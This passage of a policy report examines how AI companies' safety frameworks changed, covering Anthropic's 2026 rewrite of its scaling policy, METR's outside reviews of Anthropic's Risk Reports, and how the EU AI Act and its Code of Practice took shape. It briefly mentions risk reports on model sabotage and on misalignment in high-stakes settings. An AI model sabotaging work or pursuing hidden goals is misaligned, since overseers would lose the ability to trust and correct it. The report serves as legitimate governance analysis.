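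Showing that Google broke the Seoul commitments is harder, because a late report is not evidence that the company skipped the tests. The commitments also do not define deployment or state when a report is due, so Google could publish more than a month late and still maintain that it had complied. The parliamentarians could only ask Google to adopt a stricter reading, because the governments had appointed nobody to decide which reading was correct.

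### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the largest change to any signatory's framework on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its RSP with version 3.0. The previous version opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

In May 2025, Anthropic set out what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. It could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the stronger steps only rarely.

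A footnote also contained an escape clause. The first RSP allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but in October 2024 Anthropic broadened this exception. Anthropic might now lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the overall danger. If it did lower its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

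The promise to pause had therefore been conditional for 16 months before Anthropic dropped it. Many people had not noticed, and Williams and Freund fault the company for letting them believe the promise was firmer than it was.

| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model could help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better |
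| A model could help expert teams to develop far worse ones | ASL-4 protections expected, with details to follow | ASL-3 protections, applied to more kinds of use |
| A model could dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states | Security research projects and other internal goals; protection against states is a recommendation for the whole industry |
| The safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal, deletion or a pause | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |

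Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, which Anthropic considers likely and gives as its reason for the change.

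Two new kinds of document partly fill the gap. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it. Other changes both tightened and loosened the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic was originally supposed to share fully unredacted reports with all staff with regular clearance, but now has to share them with at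 least 200 employees.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that test results had turned out to be much less clear than it had hoped in 2023. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but it could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade others to do the same.

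Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for AI research. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework removed the threshold. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, but it was no longer obliged to.

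Its second reason was that governments had done little. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would prompt them to act. Instead, it wrote, the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety discussions had made little progress at the US federal level.

The third was that competitors had made no equivalent promise. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Companies might also be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

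Holden Karnofsky, who had set out the case for if-then commitments in 2024, led the work on the new version. According to Williams and Freund, another argument for the change was that declaring a model had crossed a high threshold could force the company into a very expensive pause, which gave it a motive to decide that the model had not crossed it. This seems to me the best argument for the rewrite, because even a company acting in good faith will be tempted to interpret ambiguous evidence in the way that avoids a pause.

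It is also an argument for letting someone else interpret the evidence. Anthropic kept the interpretation for itself and removed the consequence.

### GovAI's case for and against

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators, while keeping it would have been credible evidence of danger because pausing would have hurt the company. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable but defends the release would not have the same effect.

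They also feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. And if no company could act alone, as Anthropic argued, they thought it should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

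In its favour, they argued that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to exaggerate how little its models added to the danger. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the third. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and that it had promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if the cost was comparable.

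Williams and Freund had already thought a pause was unlikely, which makes their argument more persuasive. But the promise could be useful even if the company was unlikely to keep it in full. Anthropic says the old policy forced it to build its ASL-3 safeguards, because staff knew a launch depended on them. The new Roadmap is supposed to create the same pressure through embarrassment, which is a weaker threat to a project team than a blocked launch.

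### Whether the new policy satisfies paragraph IV

In paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, companies promise to stop when they cannot keep the remaining risk below their thresholds. The paragraph makes no exception based on what competitors do.

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that crosses its threshold for speeding up AI research, and cannot yet protect the weights from a hostile state. A rival with poor safeguards is three months behind. If Anthropic judges that the remaining risk is above the threshold, paragraph IV requires it to stop. Under version 3.0, neither of the two promises to delay applies, because the rival is close behind and not careful. Anthropic could continue after writing a report that describes the risk, compares Anthropic with its rivals and explains the benefits of going ahead. If the comparison played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit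 Trust would first have to approve the report.

So the RSP no longer contains the promise that paragraph IV calls for, and it includes a procedure for making the decision that paragraph forbids. In the new introduction, Anthropic left out the 2025 version's statement that the policy helped to satisfy the Seoul commitments.

In its defence, the company could argue that its Seoul promise still stands whether or not the RSP repeats it, because the company remains on the list of signatories. It could also argue that each company decides which risks are intolerable, and that it may count only the risk its own models add to the danger from everyone else's. If that second argument were accepted, paragraph IV would require almost nothing, since every developer in a race could cite the danger from the others' models.

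None of this shows that Anthropic has released a model that paragraph IV would have prohibited. The company wrote in February that it feared a situation in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, but that this had not yet happened. The rewrite weakened the framework, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company's conduct has also fallen short.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their safeguards depend on their rivals' before Anthropic did. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy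 itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions make OpenAI's clause narrower than Anthropic's new policy, but both are hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, because an intolerable risk does not become tolerable when a competitor also imposes it. Within a year of making the promise to stop, all three companies whose frameworks inspired the Seoul commitments had thus qualified it.

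### Two developments in November 2026

Under the July version of the RSP, Anthropic crosses the threshold for speeding up AI research if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR had access to the private version of the report and to other internal data, and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. It published its conclusions on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates"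 the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The private version was less confident than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic also told its reviewers that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Even so, it was strange to describe 1.97 as "not yet by a factor of 2" to readers who couldn't see the number.

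In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research would have needed security designed to withstand attacks by states. The current policy requires Anthropic to pursue the goals it has set itself and to arrange an outside review if it heavily redacts a Risk Report.

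Outside review is an improvement on 2023, and the public would not have learned of the understatement without it. But Anthropic controlled much of what METR could publish. METR disclosed in its companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help others go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

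Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their whole text. Anthropic made no redactions, and they did not change any conclusions while the company reviewed the text.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. He said it would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into making later models more capable.

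No clause of the RSP is known to have required this delay, so it is some evidence that a company can act cautiously without having promised to. The delay was some sacrifice for Anthropic, although the company had released two new models earlier that month, and six weeks is short compared with the indefinite pause that the old policy could have required.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the more basic objection that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work exempt from the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches still believes the delay is real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law thus gave outsiders a better reason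 to trust the announcement than the Seoul commitments did.

### No official response

No public body appears to have declared a signatory in breach of the Seoul commitments or taken action over a weakened framework. The eight companies without frameworks remained signatories. The 60 parliamentarians who wrote to Google did so as individuals, not on behalf of a committee or the government. Neither the British nor the South Korean government is known to have asked Anthropic how its new policy fits with paragraph IV.

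This is unsurprising, because the two governments never gave anyone the job. The pressure on companies has come from campaigners, nonprofits such as METR and SaferAI, and sometimes potential employees. Amodei describes asking people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices had attracted them. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that the other companies become much more interested in a practice once a few people have done this. This may well work for practices that recruits know and care about, but it is less likely to help with a footnote about competitors, which most people overlooked for more than a year.

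Anthropic has also separated its voluntary commitments from its legal obligations. It explains how it complies with European law and American state law in its Frontier Compliance Framework, and reserves the RSP for the risks it considers most important. It can therefore revise the RSP without necessarily changing the document it prepared for regulators.

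## The EU AI Act's articles on general-purpose models

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and is binding, unlike the British request of 2023 and the Seoul commitments. Several of its articles apply to providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Some of the duties resemble promises in the companies' safety frameworks, but legislators began writing the duties before any framework existed.

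### How general-purpose models entered the bill

When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it sorted AI by use. It wanted to ban a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as those in hiring and education, and leave most others alone. A model that can write poems, computer code and job advertisements had no obvious place in this scheme.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a text. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the negotiations. In late 2022, just after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the hard questions for the Commission to answer later. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led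 the Parliament's work on the bill, proposed classifying systems as high-risk if they write complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, objected that this would cover many harmless activities.

The Parliament adopted a narrower position on 14 June. It created a category of "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, but did not treat them all as high-risk. Under a new Article 28b, providers would have to show the authorities how they dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

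| Date | AI Act | Company commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament votes for duties on foundation models | |
| 21 July 2023 | | White House commitments |
| 19 September 2023 | | Anthropic's RSP |
| 17 October 2023 | News breaks of a proposed top tier of models | |
| 18 November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy call for self-regulation | |
| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament announce a deal | |
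| 18 December 2023 | | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Council gives final approval | Seoul commitments |

The Parliament voted for legal duties on model developers three months before the first safety framework came out. When negotiators reached their deal in December, Anthropic's RSP was still the only one.

### What the companies asked for

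OpenAI had started lobbying more than a year earlier. Three of its staff met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper, which *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made public. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. It described its safeguards at length, including a ban on generating images of specific people, and called its approach industry-leading. It was concerned that the draft law would still class all its general-purpose systems as high-risk.

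The white paper resembled the later safety frameworks, but OpenAI was using its safeguards to argue for lighter rules. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up the paper's message as "trust us to self-regulate".

Some of OpenAI's requests were sensible. It wanted to be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to reassess it. It also thought that drafting exam questions for a teacher to check should not count as a high-risk use. OpenAI told Time that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

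Google and Microsoft wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that use a model for a high-risk purpose. This makes sense for many harms, because a hospital knows far more than a model's developer about how its doctors will use the model. It makes less sense for a model that can help with a biological weapon, because the danger exists before anyone builds a product with it.

By October 2023 negotiators were considering a top tier for "very capable foundation models", whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and might not be fully understood. Independent auditors would examine these models regularly, and providers would need a strong strategy for reducing risk. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained companies' responses through freedom of information requests. Microsoft wanted the law to cover only the most capable models, and had earlier asked negotiators to remove references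 to independent experts. Google wanted negotiators to reject the top tier, comparing it to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing it. Meta sent governments a 134-page table of suggested rewordings.

The companies had plenty of opportunity to make these arguments. Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October 2023, of which 185 were with companies or trade associations and about one in ten were with civil society groups.

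### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

Agreement on a tiered approach seemed close after a negotiating session on 24 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. But on 10 November, France and Germany led a revolt against it, and the Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting early. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner said afterwards that he would have put the chance of a deal that day at 10% at most, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

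Both governments had a local company to protect, Mistral AI in France, founded that spring, and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared a language model to the programming language C. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), he argued that governments ban malware written in C but not the language itself. He had told a conference in October that the developers who build applications on a model should make those applications safe (*Sifted's It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe (2023)*).

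Mensch was right that a general tool has many harmless uses, but a capable model can explain to a novice how to cause harm, which the programming language C cannot do. Mistral's argument about cost was stronger, because a start-up with about 20 employees would find audits and paperwork much harder to afford than Google would. However, the tiered plan would mostly have spared smaller developers.

Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022, when he said that "we need more regulation". A year later he warned that the Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The company insisted in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications, not models.

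On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They made the same argument, that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which would work as follows:

- Every developer would publish a model card describing the model's abilities and limits, its intended use, and the results of bias studies and security red-teaming.
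- A new governance body could write guidelines and check how developers applied the model cards.
- Companies could report breaches of the code to this body, which would make suspected violations public.
- There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct the problem.

The governments rejected a separate tier for the most powerful models. They were willing to build on what companies already did, since they wanted model cards to follow "best practices within the developers community". But model cards were an older practice than if-then commitments, and a weaker one because, like the White House commitments, they put no limit on what a developer could release. The paper cites no company's safety framework, though it does cite the principles of the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a code of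 conduct for AI developers in October 2023.

Voss wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, which the Parliament already wanted in the law. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) describes the compromise text the Commission then produced. The text dropped the term "foundation models" but would still have required makers of particularly powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring.

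### The December compromise

The final talks began at 3pm on 6 December, and negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models within the first 22 hours. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, but Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that most of the binding duties the Parliament had proposed were gone, including checks on fundamental rights.

Both accounts are partly right. The three governments failed to keep binding duties and a top tier out of the law. But most general-purpose models carried only documentation and transparency duties, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha had avoided most of what they feared. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable". In March 2025 he still thought the Act had perhaps come too early and focused too much on technology, but said it was "in a workable state", according to Bertuzzi (2025).

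### Which models the Act covers

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models of the day. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology.

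Computing power is a convenient legal measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. When negotiators reached the deal, Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, thought that only GPT-4 and perhaps Gemini and one or two other models exceeded the threshold. It warned that models trained with a tenth of that computing power already posed significant risks, and that developers were getting better results from smaller models.

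The Act uses a threshold of computing power to determine whether a model faces the extra duties. The threshold did not come from Anthropic's RSP, which used growth in computing power only to trigger new tests. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is a closer parallel, since it required companies to report on models above a threshold ten times higher.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

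Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Providers of open-source models do not have to meet the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

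Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which the law firm Hogan Lovells also lists in a table (*Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). Each duty has a rough counterpart in the White House commitments.

| Article 55 | Nearest White House commitment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | Internal and external red-teaming | Providers must document the tests, but Article 55 does not require outside testers |
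| Assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, releasing and using the model | Research on societal risks | Providers must reduce the risks as well as study them |
| Report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay | Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | The law names who must receive the report |
| Maintain adequate cybersecurity | Protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Protection extends beyond unreleased weights, but "adequate" is vaguer |

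The Act is weaker on public reports about what new models can do. Under Articles 53 and 55, companies give most of this information to the authorities or to business customers, and they have to publish only a summary of training content.

The four matches are poor evidence of copying, because any regulator facing a dangerous technology would probably ask for tests, precautions, accident reports and security. Shared wording elsewhere in the Act is stronger evidence. Recital 110, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, lists possible systemic risks. Its description of cyberattack risks includes the phrase "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", which also appears in the White House commitments and the G7's Hiroshima code. The recital and the G7 code both add the risk of models "training other models", which is not in the White House text, so the EU's drafters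 probably took the list from the G7.

*The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the think tank CSIS, goes further and describes the whole Act as inspired by the G7 code. That can't be true, because the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before the G7 code existed, but the description fits this list well. Some of the companies' promises to the White House therefore reached the Act, in a recital that helps explain the law but creates no duties by itself.

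### What the Act leaves open

The Act contains no capability thresholds. A provider must assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but no article limits how much help the model may give or defines an acceptable level of risk.

Suppose two companies find that their models can correct a novice's mistakes in growing a known virus. The first blocks nearly all detailed questions about virology. The second blocks only requests that mention weapons, and concludes that the remaining risk is low because laboratory work is difficult. Both have evaluated their models, assessed the risk and done something to mitigate it. The Commission might suspect that the second company has done too little, but Article 55 alone sets no standard for how much mitigation is enough.

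Anthropic could change its RSP, but it had at least specified a threshold and the safeguards that went with it. EU legislators legally required providers to mitigate risks without deciding how much mitigation was enough.

The negotiators left this open because researchers disagreed about how to measure dangerous abilities, and a figure in the Act would have been slow to change. They also wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024. In November 2023 Benifei suggested leaving some details out of the text and letting the future AI Office develop them. He told Agence Europe (*Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*) that delegating the rules for foundation models "is not the desired scenario", but the Act largely delegated them.

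### How Article 56 let the frameworks in

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and helps companies and others to draw up codes of practice, which fill in the details. A code should identify the types of systemic risk and set out how providers will assess and manage them, in proportion to their severity and likelihood. The drafting must take "international approaches" into account.

The Act does not define that phrase. In December 2023 the obvious candidates were the G7 code and perhaps the White House commitments. But legislators set a deadline of May 2025 for the codes, and by then more companies had published safety frameworks or promised at Seoul to write them, and the EU had formally taken note of those promises. Safety frameworks had become an international approach that drafters could draw on without any change to the law. Under Recital 116, codes should also reflect the state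 of the art, and much of the state of the art on dangerous capabilities was in the companies' own documents.

Article 56 also allows the AI Office to invite all providers to "participate" in drafting the EU's Code of Practice, while civil society groups, academics and other experts "may support the process". Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later cited the international approaches required by Article 56, industry best practice and the providers' own experience as influences on the code.

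Signing a code is voluntary, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply either way. Signatories can rely on an approved code to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a detailed technical specification for the whole bloc. A company that complies with such a standard is legally presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. Under Article 55, a company that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It could submit its own safety framework, but the Commission would decide whether the framework was good enough.

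This differs from the plan France, Germany and Italy had proposed, in which codes would have replaced legal duties. The Commission also kept some control over the content, because it has to assess whether a code covers the duties in the Act and could write common rules itself if a code was not ready by August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate. The original Act also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU (RGPD's *Article 56*). Legislators removed that power in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Parliament approved in June (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

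### Frameworks or lobbying?

The evidence that safety frameworks shaped the articles of the Act is very weak. The strongest evidence is the top tier of models, which became public four weeks after Anthropic published its RSP and reflected the same worry that models might develop abilities their makers did not understand. But the tier's most distinctive feature was regular examination by independent auditors, which the RSP did not require. The foreign developments that Benifei listed the EU as watching in November 2023 were all government initiatives: the American executive order, the British summit and the G7 code. Anthropic's chief executive had presented the RSP at that summit, so an indirect influence is possible. But Anthropic itself has claimed influence on the EU's Code and not on the Act.

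There is much clearer evidence that lobbying had an influence. In September 2022, OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its output could pass for a person's, and the amendment was missing from the text that the Parliament approved the following June. Leufer said that a later exemption, for systems that merely assist human decisions, also closely matched what the company wanted. Neither example proves that OpenAI caused the change, because members such as Voss had their own objections to a broad high-risk category. The evidence that Aleph Alpha influenced the German government is stronger, since the company repeatedly met ministers and its central argument then appeared in the three-country paper. But Germany's wish for a domestic AI industry may have mattered as much as anything the company said.

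Lobbying probably helped narrow the duties, but none of them came from the companies' safety frameworks. In the documents that Perrigo and Corporate Europe Observatory describe, companies mostly asked for fewer duties or for someone else to bear them. Neither account mentions a company offering its own safety policy as a model for the law.

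## The EU Code of Practice on safety and security

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills in much of what EU legislators left out of the AI Act. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all providers, while the third, on safety and security, is for companies whose models have systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter promises to write a safety framework, follow it and show it to the AI Office.

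The companies' own frameworks had little visible effect on the Act's articles but a much clearer effect on the Code, whose drafters acknowledged some of that influence.

### The drafters

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nine of them were responsible for the safety chapter. The European Commission (2024) published their biographies when the work began:

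- Assessing risk: Matthias Samwald, who studies AI at the Medical University of Vienna; Marta Ziosi of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; and Alexander Zacherl, a former DeepMind employee who helped to build AISI's technical research team.
- Technical safeguards: Yoshua Bengio; Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the international scientific report on AI safety; and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who co-founded AISI while advising the British Technology Secretary.
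- Governance inside companies: Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; Markus Anderljung, a former deputy director of GovAI who had also worked in the UK Cabinet Office; and Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford.

Three of the nine had worked for the British government, two of them on setting up AISI. Bengio had recommended if-then commitments in *Science* earlier in 2024. These people already knew the companies' frameworks when they started, but their careers alone don't establish which ideas they brought with them.

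Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office had already received 427 submissions to a public consultation. The chairs then published three drafts, in November, December and March, and collected 354 responses to the first and 336 to the second. They also met member states and members of the European Parliament, and held separate workshops with the companies that would have to follow the Code. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks.

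### What the first two drafts borrowed

Several passages in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) resemble the frameworks or the Seoul commitments too closely to be a coincidence. For example, the chairs suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a model with "capability X" would need "Y risk mitigations". Two months earlier, Holden Karnofsky had also used X for the capability and Y for the risk mitigations.

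The chairs gave the example of testing a model during training at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's first RSP used the same interval, while OpenAI had chosen twofold and Google DeepMind sixfold. In the second draft, the chairs changed the example to every two- to fourfold increase, which also included OpenAI's figure.

The link to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul, is just as clear. Companies could redact anything in their published reports that would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", a phrase from paragraph VII of the commitments. They also had to define a level at which a risk would be "intolerable" without safeguards, as in paragraph II. The chairs named the commitments among their sources, along with the G7 code, the Bletchley Declaration and a review of existing best practices.

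The first draft also introduced the Code's central document, a "Safety and Security Framework" in which each company would set out its policies for managing systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the final version of this document as similar to the policies companies already had.

In December, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* relied more openly on companies. It added "industry best practice" and providers' experience to its stated sources. The drafters chose which risks every company must assess partly by considering whether developers or scientists had already shown that they could assess them. Companies would also have to keep improving their Frameworks, taking into account similar policies that others had published.

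Statements by the Code's drafters therefore support Anthropic's 2026 claim that voluntary standards like its own helped inform the Code. The drafters also credited many other sources and did not single out Anthropic in any draft.

### What changed by July 2025

The final chapter omitted most of the borrowed wording, including the if-then formula and the fourfold interval, so anyone who compared only the finished Code with the RSP would underestimate the connection. Some of the substance also changed.

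| Subject | Earlier draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during training | First draft: regular milestones, such as every fourfold rise in effective compute | Trigger points that each company chooses and justifies |
| Comparing companies' thresholds | Second draft: a common scale where possible, following any AI Office guidance | No common scale |
| Outside say over a release | First draft: the company states when it needs input or authorisation from outsiders such as the AI Office | The company states whether outsiders influence the decision, and how |
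| Numerical targets | Second draft: for example, 10% of a large company's research hours on exploratory safety work | None |
| Weighing benefits against risks | First draft: a cost-benefit analysis could justify going ahead | The risk must be acceptable |
| Large-scale discrimination | First and second drafts: a risk every company must assess | One of many risks to consider when looking for others |
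| Report on a new model | First draft: sent to the AI Office before the decision to release | Sent by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Publication | First draft: the framework and reports, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

Most of the changes in these rows gave companies more freedom. The second row matters most for reliance. Under the December draft, the AI Office could have issued guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable, and companies would have followed it when choosing their thresholds. The July text has no equivalent provision.

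In the first draft of the Code, a company could continue with a risky model by presenting a cost-benefit analysis, much as Anthropic now can under the RSP it adopted in February 2026. The final Code does not include this option.

The drafters explained some of their decisions, including why they dropped a reporting requirement. In November they had wanted the AI Office to receive the same report that a company used for its own decision. Some respondents warned that lawyers might then insist on approving any internal research into systemic risk, which would discourage staff from doing it. The drafters asked for the company's reasoning instead. The warning is plausible, but a company that wanted to keep its internal reports private would also have reason to give it. The draft does not identify the respondents.

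In the third draft, the chairs dropped numerical performance indicators and sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The indicators were among the few requirements in the drafts that an outsider could have checked by counting, though many were easy to mock. One called for the engineering hours spent drawing out a model's dangerous abilities to reach 75% of those spent on the company's largest non-safety project, a target that a company could meet by assigning a lot of people to do the work badly.

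### What a signatory promises

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments, each divided into measures. The process it describes starts with a general policy and ends with a decision about one model.

Measure 1.1 covers the contents of the Framework. A company must describe its risk thresholds, the safeguards required at each one, when it will run extra tests, who is responsible for what, and how it will update the document. It must also estimate when its models will pass the highest threshold they have reached so far. The company must approve the Framework internally at least two weeks before releasing the model.

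Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a company defines thresholds, called systemic risk tiers, for each risk, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached, so that a company can't run out of thresholds as its models improve. The company must then explain how its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

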